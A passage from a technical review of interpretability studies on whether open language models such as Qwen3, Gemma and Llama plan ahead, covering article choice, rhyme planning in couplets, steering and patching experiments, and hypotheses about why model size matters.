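The 4B and 8B models have some of the same mechanisms as the 14B model but don't always activate them. In the cases that needed "an", they had many planned-word features active when they chose correctly and far fewer when they did not. The 14B model had many active whether or not it chose correctly, and the 0.6B and 1.7B models had few either way. Boosting works in the 4B and 8B models because it strengthens features that are present but too weak to overcome the default. Hanna and Ameisen call these mechanisms nascent.

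Weak tools probably don't explain why the smallest models lack such features. The transcoders for all five models have 163,840 features per layer, so the smallest models' dictionaries were as large as the 14B model's. A transcoder can still miss a feature for other reasons.

### Verbs, Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

The a/an result might not show planning, because a model could treat "an accountant" as a single unit that spans two tokens. Hanna and Ameisen therefore also used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". A model is much less likely to store "is 1 dog left" as a unit.

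They also tried Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender. "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" ("the sea animal with eight tentacles is") should continue with "el pulpo" ("the octopus"). The table gives the recall of the harder form in each test.

| Test | Examples | Harder form | 0.6B and 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | 458 | "an" | 0 | Partial | Partial, higher | Above 0.8 |
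| is/are | 360 | "is" | Mostly wrong | Just below chance | Perfect | Perfect |
| el/la | 411 | "la" | 0.6 at most | 0.6 at most | 0.6 at most | 0.6 at most |

The threshold therefore depends on the task. An 8B model plans well enough to choose "is" but not reliably enough to choose "an". The small models could do the arithmetic but failed to choose the right verb. They gave the right number even after the researchers supplied the wrong verb, producing sentences such as "there are 1 dog". The 14B and 32B models were much worse at giving the right number after a wrong verb, and tended to write "1" after "is" whatever the right answer was. They seem to give more weight to making the number agree with the verb.

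In the is/are test, removing and boosting features had much the same effect as in the a/an test, but only for sentences that needed "is". Features for the number 1 were more common than features for larger numbers. Hanna and Ameisen could not tell whether the models lack features for larger numbers or the transcoders failed to capture them.

The Spanish test was much less successful. Recall of "la" rose with size but never exceeded 0.6, few planned-word features were active, and interventions on them had little effect. The features that were found responded to the noun in English, which has no grammatical gender. The researchers suggest that Qwen3 is weak in languages other than English and Chinese.

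Chinese usually puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". Horses, birds and paintings each take a different one. The researchers wrote ten sentences that stop just before the measure word, and replaced the planned-word features from one sentence with those from another. This produced the other sentence's measure word about 20% of the time in the smallest model and 52% in the 14B model. Blocking indirect routes roughly halved the effect. The results suggest that the mechanism is not limited to English, though the test used only ten sentences.

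The threshold also depends on training. Base versions of Qwen3 from 1.7B upwards had slightly higher recall of "an" than the chat-tuned versions. In the is/are test, only the chat-tuned versions reached high recall of "is".

### Steering the answer to a question

*What's the plan?* approached the same question without transcoders. The researchers paired similar nouns, one that takes "an" and one that takes "a", such as "eye" and "heart" or "elephant" and "whale". For each noun, they wrote questions that suggest it as the answer. They computed a steering vector from the difference between a model's average activity on the "heart" questions and on the "eye" questions. They added this vector at a single token near the end of a new question, before the model began its answer. They chose the layer and token where steering worked best.

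If a model plans forward, steering it towards "heart" should make it answer "heart" more often. If it plans backward, it should also write "a" rather than "an" more often, even though the question still suggests "eye". The articles shifted in the predicted direction in all 23 models, which came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and had between 1B and 32B parameters. Nearly every model was included in both base and chat-tuned versions, so the 23 cover only about a dozen distinct sizes.

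Steering changed the nouns themselves less completely. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering toward another produced that other noun far less often than a question about it would have. Steering worked better on neutral questions, such as "What large mammal is endangered?", where chat-tuned models responded more strongly than base models. The researchers suggest that a model spreads its plan for an answer over several tokens and layers, so steering at one place captures only part of it.

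The article shift may not be evidence of backward planning, because the steering vector contains everything that distinguishes the "heart" questions from the "eye" questions, possibly including a signal that the answer takes "a". Steering could then change the article directly, without any representation of the noun. Hanna and Ameisen avoided this problem by intervening on features for particular words and blocking their indirect effects.

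The researchers came closest to separating these explanations in a small is/are test on Gemma 3 27B, with questions such as how many of seven keys are left after the loss of four. When the right answer was 1, steering towards 3 made the model write "are" in 53% of cases but never "3", so steering seems to have changed the verb directly. When the right answer was 3, steering towards 1 produced "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. Here steering does seem to have changed the plan, because the model never answered "1" when the researchers wrote "is" into the prompt instead of steering. But the model wrote "is" 93% of the time on the keys question. If that was one of the ten test questions whose right answer was 3, it accounts for nearly all of the 9.4%.

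### A forecast of the next word in models of 1B to 3B

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026), a later study, gives more detailed evidence for small models. It tested chat-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on sound, not spelling ("an hour", "a university"), so Kim and Lee first looked for a direction in the models' initial token vectors that separates vowel sounds from consonant sounds. They fitted it on words whose spelling and sound agree, and tested it on exceptions like "hour". It classified 41 of 41 exceptions correctly in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma.

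They then tested whether a model uses the sound of a word it has not yet written to choose between "a" and "an". Using Wikipedia text, they fitted a linear map from the model's activity where it chooses the article to its activity one token later, where it chooses the next word. In late layers, the next word was among the top five predictions from the mapped activity about 90% of the time, far more often than when they did the same at random tokens. They ran the map in reverse to find the direction for vowel sounds at the earlier position, and set the activity along it to the value typical of the other article. At the best layers, this switched the model's choice of article in 84% to 90% of cases.

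This is good evidence that even a 1B model can have information about the next word when it chooses an article. It is weaker evidence that the word determines the article. The effect appeared in late layers, where the activity may already reflect the article the model is about to write, and because "an" predicts a vowel sound, the direction may partly represent the article. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their method does not identify the exact computation. They also kept only passages in which the model's top prediction was right for both the article and the following word, so the results don't measure how often small models get "an" right.

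### Why the thresholds differ

Hanna and Ameisen's 14B threshold is based on whether models write "an" without intervention when the noun requires it, while the 1B figure is based on whether steering changes the article. A model's article can respond to steering even if the model doesn't write "an" correctly on its own. This happens when information about the next word affects the article but is usually too weak to overcome a preference for "a", as Hanna and Ameisen found in the 4B and 8B models. Measured by response to intervention, their threshold would be about 4B.

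The prompts probably widened the gap. *What's the plan?* used only questions that at least two of three models with 4B to 8B parameters could answer, and began every prompt with two sample answers, "a bicycle" and "an airplane". Hanna and Ameisen gave one randomly chosen example, which would contain "a" about three times out of four and so might strengthen the preference for "a".

The evidence is mixed for models below 4B. Hanna and Ameisen found few planned-word features in Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B, whereas the two steering studies found effects in models of 1B to 3B. Other model families may develop the mechanism at smaller sizes than Qwen3 does, or steering may change the article without involving a plan. Testing Gemma 3 1B with the transcoders Google DeepMind has published could help decide between these explanations.

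### Looking further ahead

All these tests concern the word immediately after the one the model is choosing. How much further ahead models prepare seems to depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial tasks. They compressed each model's activity on a prompt into one of a limited set of codes, and did the same for its last-layer activity at each token it then wrote. They measured the mutual information between the two codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

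For text that followed an artificial grammar, the model's activity on the prompt had high mutual information with the next token and little with later ones. By the tenth token after that, mutual information had fallen to about a fifth of its initial value, and it fell similarly fast in a larger model with 0.3B parameters. In a second task, the prompt listed connections between numbered points and the model had to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Mutual information stayed high for later steps in this task, and on routes with two intermediate points it was higher for the second point than for the first. The researchers compare this to a person working backwards from the goal, but note that the point next to the goal may simply be easier to determine.

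Each map had two correct routes and a decoy. When a model wrote one correct route, its activity on the prompt had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the other correct route as with the decoy on short routes, and 1.45 times as much on long ones. This might mean that the model considers alternatives before choosing. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, objects that such a result has other explanations. The activity might encode the connections in the prompt without the model following the unused route, or the added network might learn to reconstruct the route.

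Sion tried to rule out such explanations in a separate experiment that changed which unchosen route continued but kept the activity for the candidate routes identical. A probe identified the continuing route only 52.1% of the time, no better than chance. Sion does not treat this as proof that models lack such representations, since a different method might find them.

On ordinary text, open models show little sign of preparing many tokens ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on three open models to predict later tokens in general text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than guessing from word frequency. Linear probes trained on 1,000 passages could miss a lot, but they would probably have found a strong, general tendency to prepare that far ahead.

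Hanna and Ameisen also tested plans of intermediate length. They boosted features for words such as "night" and "dream" while Qwen3 models continued simple stories, and checked whether the models led up to the word, as in "had a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often, but even the 14B model used the word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to suit it in only about 10% of continuations.

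## Do large open models plan rhymes as Claude does?

Choosing "an" before "accountant" requires planning one word ahead, while planning the rhyme in a couplet requires looking about eight tokens past the line break. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this in the carrot couplet, with its plan held on the line break. Four studies from 2026 looked for similar planning in open models. In nearly all the models that could rhyme, up to Llama 3.1 70B, the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line and hardly at all on the line break. The clear exceptions were two Google models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The studies disagree about whether open models write the rest of the second line to suit its rhyme.

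### Fetching the rhyme late in the line

Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3 32B write first lines on 43 topics and kept 985 of the lines. They used new lines because a model might have memorized published poems. Each Qwen3 model then wrote a second line, taking its most likely token at each step, and the researchers used a pronunciation dictionary to check whether the two lines rhymed. The 14B model rhymed exactly in about 60% of couplets, and in about 80% when words that only share a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page", also counted. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", it wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit". The 0.6B model wrote "And where the stars are born, they sing", which does not rhyme.

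For up to 100 successful couplets per model, the researchers built attribution graphs that trace back from the rhyming word. In the larger models, the graphs mostly show the same sequence:

1. The model begins the second line with little sign of the coming rhyme.
2. Towards the end of the line, features that mark the approaching end of a line of poetry become active.
3. These features make the model attend to the end of the first line, and attention brings over features for its sound, such as "-ayed".
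4. The sound features stay active until the model writes a word that fits, such as "laid" after a first line ending in "stayed".

Hanna and Ameisen tested these steps by changing the features. When they multiplied the near-end features by five after only three tokens of the second line, every model larger than 0.6B produced a rhyme more than two words early. Some lines contained several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed the near-end features, the models larger than 0.6B rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets that all of them had rhymed before, although the lines stayed fluent. Redirecting the five attention heads that these features influenced most also reduced rhyming, but by less.

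These models mostly start the second line without planning the rhyme and retrieve it when they need it. To test whether the sound stored at the end of the first line controls the rhyme, the researchers suppressed that sound's features at that point and added the features of a different sound, taken from another couplet, at seven times their normal strength. The 8B and 14B models then rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time.

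The true influence may be larger, because the search for sound features missed some. For "-ayed", Qwen3 combines a feature for the vowel with one for the "d" instead of using a single feature. In their joint overview of work on open models, Lindsey and colleagues describe a similar mixture for words that rhyme with "bent", with features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" alongside a dedicated "-ent" feature. They could not tell whether the models work this way or the transcoders split one feature into several.

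### Steering at the last word and at the line break

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues also steered rhymes in the 23 models from their question test. They chose ten rhyme families, or sets of words that rhyme, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines per family to compute steering vectors and 20 for testing. They computed the vectors as in the question test, using lines from two rhyme families, and multiplied them by 1.5. They added the vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and sampled 50 second lines for each test line. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

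Steering at the last word worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the original one. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were the weakest at rhyming. Steering at the line break strongly affected only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both base and chat-tuned versions.

SAE features are consistent with this difference. One feature in Gemma 2 9B is active on words that rhyme with "night". In a couplet with that rhyme, it is also active on the line break after the first line, but not on the one after the second, where no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the rhyming words but not on the line break.

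Maar's team also looked for the parts of Gemma 2 9B that pass the rhyme on to later words. They steered the chat-tuned version at the line break and found two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, that read the steering vector. They then ran the model without steering but gave these two heads the outputs they had in the steered run. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the model normally headed for "every trick", and steering towards "-ain" turned this into "sun and rain". The score of the steered continuation minus that of the normal one was −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it. Changing only the two heads gave 4.61, so they account for 89% of the effect:

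$$\frac{4.61 - (-2.6)}{5.48 - (-2.6)} = \frac{7.21}{8.08} \approx 0.89$$

In three other couplets, the two heads accounted for 59%, 66% and 93%. Four couplets are a small sample, but the effect is large enough to leave little doubt that these heads matter. They attend to the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line, but usually influence the next word only near the end of the second line. Gemma 2 9B therefore resembles Qwen3 in its timing, even though Gemma keeps a copy of the rhyme on the line break.

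### The move to the line break in Gemma 3 27B

Ma and Rui compared the information present at the line break with the information the model uses, in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They first trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the word that would end the second line. For each model, they took the accuracy of a probe on the line break, subtracted the accuracy of a probe on the first token of the second line, and reported the largest gap at any layer. In Gemma 3, the gap rose from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. It was indistinguishable from zero in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of up to 8B, but clearly positive in the largest model of each family.

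The activity at the line break may just copy the sound of the word before it, without the model using that information later, so the researchers tested this with activation patching. They wrote five pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". The two words in each pair have similar meanings, so the topic of the poem hardly changes. While the model wrote a second line after "fright", they replaced its activity at one token with the activity from the "fear" run and checked whether the new line rhymed with "fear". One line that did ended in "someone would appear".

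In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word worked well in the early layers and much less well from about layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth, and it changed the rhyme in 63% of samples at layer 33. In Ma and Rui's terms, the planning site had moved from the last word to the line break. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the last word worked at every layer, and patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer. The table shows how often the rhyme changed when the researchers patched all layers at once.

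| Family | Sizes | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 1%, 15%, 42%, 53%, 63%, 76% | 7%, 2%, 7%, 2%, 7%, 1% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 37%, 78%, 90%, 85% | 1%, 0%, 0%, 67% |
| Llama 3 | 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B | 59%, 87%, 79%, 75% | 2%, 0%, 0%, 2% |

The probe at the line break in Llama 3.1 70B could predict the rhyme, but the model's output hardly depended on that information. The probe signal's growth with model size is therefore poor evidence that larger models plan more.

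The comparison used only five pairs of lines, and the rate at layer 33 varied from 40% to 90% between pairs. But Ma and Rui repeated it with steering vectors, using ten rhyme sounds and 100 training lines for each. Steering at the line break produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma 3 27B, but had no clear effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B. The contrast between the models therefore does not depend on the choice of five pairs.

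The researchers also found which attention heads in Gemma 3 27B carry the rhyme information to the line break. They ranked the heads by how strongly the line break attended to the last word through them, then patched the top heads together. Patching up to three heads did almost nothing, while patching five changed the rhyme in 46% of samples. In a stricter test, they changed only the last word's activity, recorded the five heads' resulting output at the line break, and inserted only that output into an otherwise normal run. This changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break. All five heads are in layers 28 and 30, where the rhyme information moves to the line break, and randomly chosen sets of heads had no effect.

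An experiment in *What's the plan?* seems to conflict with this result. The researchers blocked all later tokens in Gemma 3 27B from attending to the last word, to the line break, or to both. The model could no longer rhyme well with both blocked, but it still could with only one blocked, so the last word is still usable when the line break is blocked. Both results make sense if the model keeps two copies of the rhyme, one on the last word and one on the line break. Patching the last word at a late layer would leave the original rhyme on the line break, and the model would use that copy. With attention to the line break blocked, the model could still use the copy on the last word.

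### A plan, or a word the model looks back at?

Successful patching at the last word is weak evidence of planning. In the lowest layers, the residual stream at a word contains little besides the word itself, so patching "fear" over "fright" there is almost the same as typing "fear" into the prompt. Ma and Rui's examples of successful patches come mostly from the first three layers. Any model that rhymes should pass this test, even if it computes the rhyme only at the last moment. The results for models of 1B to 8B parameters therefore show that these models rhyme with the word they have read, but not when they choose the rhyming word.

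Hanna and Ameisen count the stored sound as forward planning because their definition covers planned concepts as well as planned words. A stricter definition would require a representation of the later word, but the sound of "stayed" belongs to an earlier word and fits "laid", "played" and "afraid" equally well.

Gemma 3 27B stores the rhyme on the line break, which is somewhat better evidence of planning. A line break has no sound of its own, so the model must move the rhyme there before it writes the second line. But it may be copying only the sound, for use in later words. Haiku did more, since its line break carried features for particular words as well as for a sound.

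Maar's team also tested whether models plan a specific word rather than only a rhyme sound. They had Claude write first lines that strongly suggest "night" or "light" as the next rhyme, kept those that worked at least 80% of the time, and computed a steering vector from the difference between the two sets. They applied it at the line break after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so a stored sound could not make one more likely than the other. Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and at most 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The team suggest that the ability to plan a specific word may emerge as models get larger.

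This is the best sign that Gemma 3 27B's line break holds something like a chosen word, but it is a modest one because only a handful of first lines passed the filter. Lines that suggest "night" probably also differ in subject from lines that suggest "light", so the vector could have changed the topic, which then led to the word. An attribution graph for a Gemma 3 27B couplet could show whether features for particular words are active on the line break, and the transcoders needed to build one are public.

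### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

*What's the plan?* tests for backward planning by regeneration. The researchers take a couplet the model has written, delete the first line and the last word of the second, and have the model fill in the missing word. For example, it gets "And stood for years, enduring every" with no sign that the line comes from a poem or should rhyme with "brick". If it often produces "trick" or another word in the same rhyme family, the wording of the line must favor that sound. The chance level is the average rate at which words from the other rhyme families appeared.

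All 23 models beat this chance level. When the researchers regenerated lines written under steering, the models produced the new rhyme family almost as often as they produced the original family from unsteered lines. The steered lines therefore led up to the new rhyme about as well as unsteered lines led up to the original one.

Hanna and Ameisen got a mostly negative result for Qwen3 with a different test. They took second lines written with and without steering, removed the last word from each, and had the models finish both while steering them towards the new rhyme. A line written for the new rhyme should make that rhyme more likely, but the models produced it about equally often from either line. When the models finished the steered lines without steering, they produced the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

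Steering changed the middle of the line in the 8B and 14B models, where steered and unsteered lines diverged earlier than two lines that differed only through random sampling. In the 0.6B and 1.7B models, steering had no more effect than sampling did. The larger models did not use these changes to prepare for the new rhyme, although the results were slightly in that direction.

The groups may disagree partly because they steered with different things. A vector averaged over lines that end in "-ight" includes the sound, but many of those lines are probably about night and light, so the vector may also shift the poem's subject. In a line about darkness, "night" is a likely ending even without planning. Hanna and Ameisen instead picked features that respond to several short word pieces with the same vowel or final consonant. Such pieces should carry little meaning, so steering with these features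 should change the rhyme but not the subject. The poem's subject can also affect the regeneration test without steering, because a first line about the evening leads to a second line about the evening, and some rhymes suit that subject better than others.

The regeneration test also removes only the last word, so it cannot distinguish a line planned around the rhyme from one where the model settles on the rhyme just before the end. For example, "Bathed in a golden" is enough to suggest "light". Hanna and Ameisen found a mechanism that could produce this effect. In a small minority of Qwen3 14B's couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", becomes active shortly before the model writes a phrase like "in the night". These plans cover a few words at most, but together with shared subject matter they could explain why every model passes the regeneration test.

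Maar's team also measured where in the line steering first changed the model's prediction. Steering changed more predictions in larger models, but the position of the first change varied much less with model size. We would expect a clearer difference in position if large models planned the whole line and small ones planned only its ending.

### The line break in models of up to 2.6B parameters

The newest of the four studies, by Jacopin, uses models of 0.6B to 2.6B parameters and includes a patching test that needs neither features nor a steering strength. Jacopin wrote pairs of three-line poem openings for Gemma 2 2B that differed only in the last word. He replaced the model's activity on the line break after that word, at every layer, with the activity from the other poem, and let the model write the fourth line.

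With patching, the rhyme moved in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without it, a difference that could be chance. The test was sensitive enough to detect an effect in 1.4% of lines. The two poems' activity on the line break did differ, so this small model also stores something there about the preceding word but does not use it for the rhyme. The patch did make the new line begin with the other poem's third-line ending more often, in 33 cases instead of 4. These results agree with Ma and Rui's for Gemma 3 1B and 4B, and with the steering results in *What's the plan?*, where only the two larger Gemma models responded clearly at the line break.

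Jacopin could run the patching test only on Gemma, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed in at most 8% of lines with these prompts, too few to test whether it plans rhymes. How well a small model rhymes depends a lot on the prompt, though. In Ma and Rui's experiment, patching the last word changed the rhyme in 59% of the 1B Llama's couplets, so the model must have rhymed far more often there.

Jacopin also reran the steering from *What's the plan?* on three of its 23 models, with mixed results. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering cut the share of lines with the original rhyme from 60% to 30%, as expected. In Gemma 2 2B, a weaker version raised that share by 20 percentage points. The steering vector was about ten times as long in Gemma 2 2B as in Llama 3.2 3B, so using one multiplier for all models may push some much harder than others. However, Jacopin steered at a fixed depth, about four fifths of the way through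 each model, while Maar's team picked the best layer for each model and found that last-word steering worked best in lower layers. The rerun is therefore more useful as a warning about comparing steering effects between model families than as a test of whether last-word steering works.

### Size and model family

The studies differ in the number of models, the amount of text and the kind of intervention, and only two tested whether the second line leads up to the rhyme.

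| Study | Models | Test material | Intervention | Where it moved the rhyme | Did the line lead up to the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | 5 Qwen3 models, 0.6B to 14B | 985 first lines; up to 100 rhymed couplets per model for the graphs | Swapping sound features | End of the first line, mainly at 8B and 14B | Little sign of it |
| *What's the plan?* | 23 models, 1B to 32B | 1,050 first lines; 1,000 couplets for each of 20 pairs of rhyme families | Steering with average differences | Last word in all; line break in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | Above chance in all |
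| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | 1,200 couplets for probes; 5 pairs of lines, 20 samples each, for patching | Patching | Last word in nearly all; line break only in Gemma 3 27B | Not tested |
| Jacopin | 4 models, 0.6B to 2.6B | 1,260 patched lines in Gemma 2 2B | Patching and feature steering | Next to the rhyming word; not the line break | Not tested |

Larger models are clearly better at rhyming. In Qwen3, both the share of couplets that rhyme and the effect of patching the last word increase with the number of parameters. These two trends are hard to separate because patching can only redirect a rhyme in a model that rhymes. Maar's team likewise found that all their planning measures rose together with rhyming ability, but some no longer moved together when the team kept only the cases where a model rhymed reliably.

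Model family and training also affect how well a model rhymes. The chat-tuned Gemma 3 1B rhymed slightly more often than the chat-tuned Qwen3 8B, and chat-tuned models generally rhymed better than their base versions. Gemma's vocabulary may be one reason it did well, since about 70% of the rhyming words in the test were single tokens for Gemma models, compared with 51% for Llama and Qwen. But the results hardly changed when the researchers used only first lines ending in a word that was a single token for every model.

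Parameter count does not predict which models use the line break. Gemma 2 9B uses it, while the larger Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B do not. Within Gemma 3, the 27B model uses it and the 12B model does not, which would fit a size threshold for that family, but one model above the threshold is not enough to establish it. Tokenization does not explain the pattern either. Qwen3 and Llama 3 merge a comma and the line break after it into one token, while Gemma 3 keeps them separate, but the 4B and 12B Gemma 3 models also keep them separate and do not use the line break. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause is the design of Gemma 3 27B or its training.

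It is also unclear what a model gains by using the line break. Patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in about three quarters of Llama 3.1 70B's and Qwen3 32B's couplets, so these models can rhyme reliably by looking back at that word. The two Gemma models that use the line break scored well on the planning measures in *What's the plan?*, but the paper could not determine whether using the line break was the reason.

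## Why would size matter, and where does it not?

Llama 3.1 70B does not use the line break for its rhymes, while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B does. But in Qwen3, larger models are clearly better at choosing "an" over "a". Researchers have proposed several reasons why larger models might have more abstract features and plan more, and these reasons lead to different predictions about small models.

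### Room for more concepts

One explanation is that larger models can store more concepts. Models represent concepts as overlapping directions, so a wider residual stream has room for more of them at the same error rate, including ones that rarely help predict the next token. If this is right, small models should have the common concepts and lack the rare ones. The multilingual results fit this, since the concepts that small models share across languages are mostly grammar, everyday words and simple facts.

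A model's capacity may limit which procedures it learns, as well as which concepts. Hanna and Ameisen argue that whether a model plans in a task depends on its capacity and on the task's complexity, frequency and effect on the training loss. Models would then learn to plan one task at a time, without acquiring a general planning skill.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested how many questions like "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", which require two facts in sequence, transformers of different sizes could learn to answer. The results fit the hypothesis that a model must learn each fact twice to answer without writing out intermediate steps. One possible reason is that layers run in a fixed order. The model has to find Bob's mother in an earlier layer and her boss in a later one, so a fact that can serve as either step needs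 a copy in both places. However, the researchers looked for these duplicate facts with probes and found no evidence of them. When models wrote out the intermediate step, learning each fact once seemed to be enough. With some datasets, very small models memorised the answers to individual questions, although combining facts would have worked better.

### Planning as a late lesson

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is also hard to learn. A model has to represent a later word and learn how that word should change the words before it. This effect differs from task to task, so the mechanism for choosing "an" does not help with writing couplets. They therefore expect models to learn planning only after using up easier ways to reduce their loss.

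A rough calculation shows why a model might learn to plan articles before it plans lines of verse. In the a/an test, 23% of the descriptions need "an". A model that predicts from this proportion alone has an average loss of about 0.54 nats per article, compared with zero for a model that always anticipates the noun. In a couplet, a model can get most of the benefit by looking back at the first line just before it writes the rhyme, as Qwen3 does. Planning the rhyme earlier helps only to predict the words in between, and many different words can lead up to the same rhyme. Couplets are also much rarer than articles.

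This account predicts that the size threshold will vary by task and that forward planning will come before backward planning. Both predictions hold for Qwen3, where 8B was enough for "is" but not for "an", and the larger models carried a rhyme forward without writing the line to fit it. But Hanna and Ameisen offer the account as a hypothesis, and they compared finished models rather than following any through training.

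### Training on the correct previous word

During pre-training, a model predicts each token from the true preceding text, even if it would have written something different. This is called teacher forcing. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text still supplies it, and the model can then predict "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan.

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a simple task that requires looking ahead. Each problem is a map on which several separate paths lead out from a central point. The prompt lists the links between points in random order and names the end of one path as the goal, and the model has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. Working backwards from the goal is easy, because each point has only one predecessor. Working forwards, only the first step is hard,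 because the model must choose between paths. After that, it can follow the links.

Teacher forcing gives the model the correct first step while it learns to predict the later ones. The model therefore learns to follow links, and predicting the later steps no longer trains it to trace the path back from the goal. Only predicting the first step can still train this, and the loss on that step does not reward a partly correct trace. If tracing the path takes five operations and the model has ten candidates for each, there are 100,000 combinations, and one wrong operation will usually give a wrong first step.

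The models fitted up to 200,000 training maps perfectly but failed on new maps of the same shape. With five paths, they found the right one about 20% of the time, which is chance. This happened with transformers trained from scratch, with GPT-2 large, which had already been trained on ordinary text, and with Mamba, which does not use attention. When given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

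Even models trained from scratch learned the task when they had to write the path backwards. When the researchers hid the correct earlier steps during training, the models solved some of the easier maps, but in most cases they could no longer fit even the training data. Since models of the same design learned the reversed task, the original failure came from the form of the training, not from a lack of capacity.

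It is uncertain how far this carries over to language. In ordinary text, the words between a plan and its goal give many partial clues. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that teacher forcing also makes models worse at writing stories in which an early conflict depends on a backstory revealed later, but they did not test this. Ustaomeroglu's team found that small models can learn other route-finding tasks well enough to represent later steps in advance.

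### Reinforcement learning and instruction tuning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own text and receives a reward for the result, so its earlier words limit what it can write well later. If it writes "a" when the next word should be "accountant", it must either continue with "a accountant" or change the noun. Hanna and Ameisen therefore expect this kind of training to put more pressure on models to plan. If they are right, two models of the same size could differ a lot in how much they plan.

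There is little direct evidence for this. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mostly makes the good answers it could already give more likely. The paper shows that when the reward depends only on the outcome, improving much on the base model can take exponentially many reward checks in the worst case. If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens existing abilities, it might help Qwen3 4B and 8B, which have weak planning mechanisms, more than the 0.6B and 1.7B models, which have hardly any.

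*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compared a model's neurons before and after reasoning training. A language model sorted the neurons into classes, and each class made up about the same share of neurons in both versions, which suggests that the training changed the model's overall computation only slightly. But this measure is coarse, because a planning mechanism could become much stronger without changing these shares.

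The effect of instruction tuning depended on the task. The base Qwen3 models were slightly better than the tuned ones at choosing "an", but only the tuned models learned to choose "is" reliably. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training data. Choosing an article is similar to predicting ordinary text, while the is/are test involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises. Tuning therefore seems to improve the skills covered by its training data, not planning in general.

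### From Dallas to Austin in three models

If size were decisive, small models should lack the two-step reasoning found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas partly by way of an intermediate step, Texas. Lindsey and colleagues tested these steps by swapping Texas for California and by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and Haiku gave other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but left the Texas features nearly unchanged.

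In a joint overview published in August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues report that Gemma 2 2B handles a similar prompt about Dallas much as Haiku does. It first activates Texas features and then features for saying "Austin", and it also has shortcut paths straight from Dallas to Austin. Hanna and Ameisen cite this resemblance as evidence that some circuits generalise across model families and sizes.

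*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeated the case study in the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's own neurons. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers first had to show that neurons were a reasonable choice. In a standard test where the model picks the verb form that matches a subject, they set all but a small set of neurons to their average values and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. They also checked whether removing the small set destroyed the preference. About 200 neurons did nearly perfectly on both checks, so the neuron circuits were about as compact as circuits made of SAE features. The researchers achieved this by measuring the activity of individual neurons instead of the MLP's combined output, and by using a better method for estimating each neuron's influence.

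They then wrote 50 questions about the capital of the state containing a given city. For the Dallas question, the method selected 257 influential neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in Haiku: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

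| Model | Tool | Evidence for the Texas step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features | Swapping in California features gives "Sacramento" |
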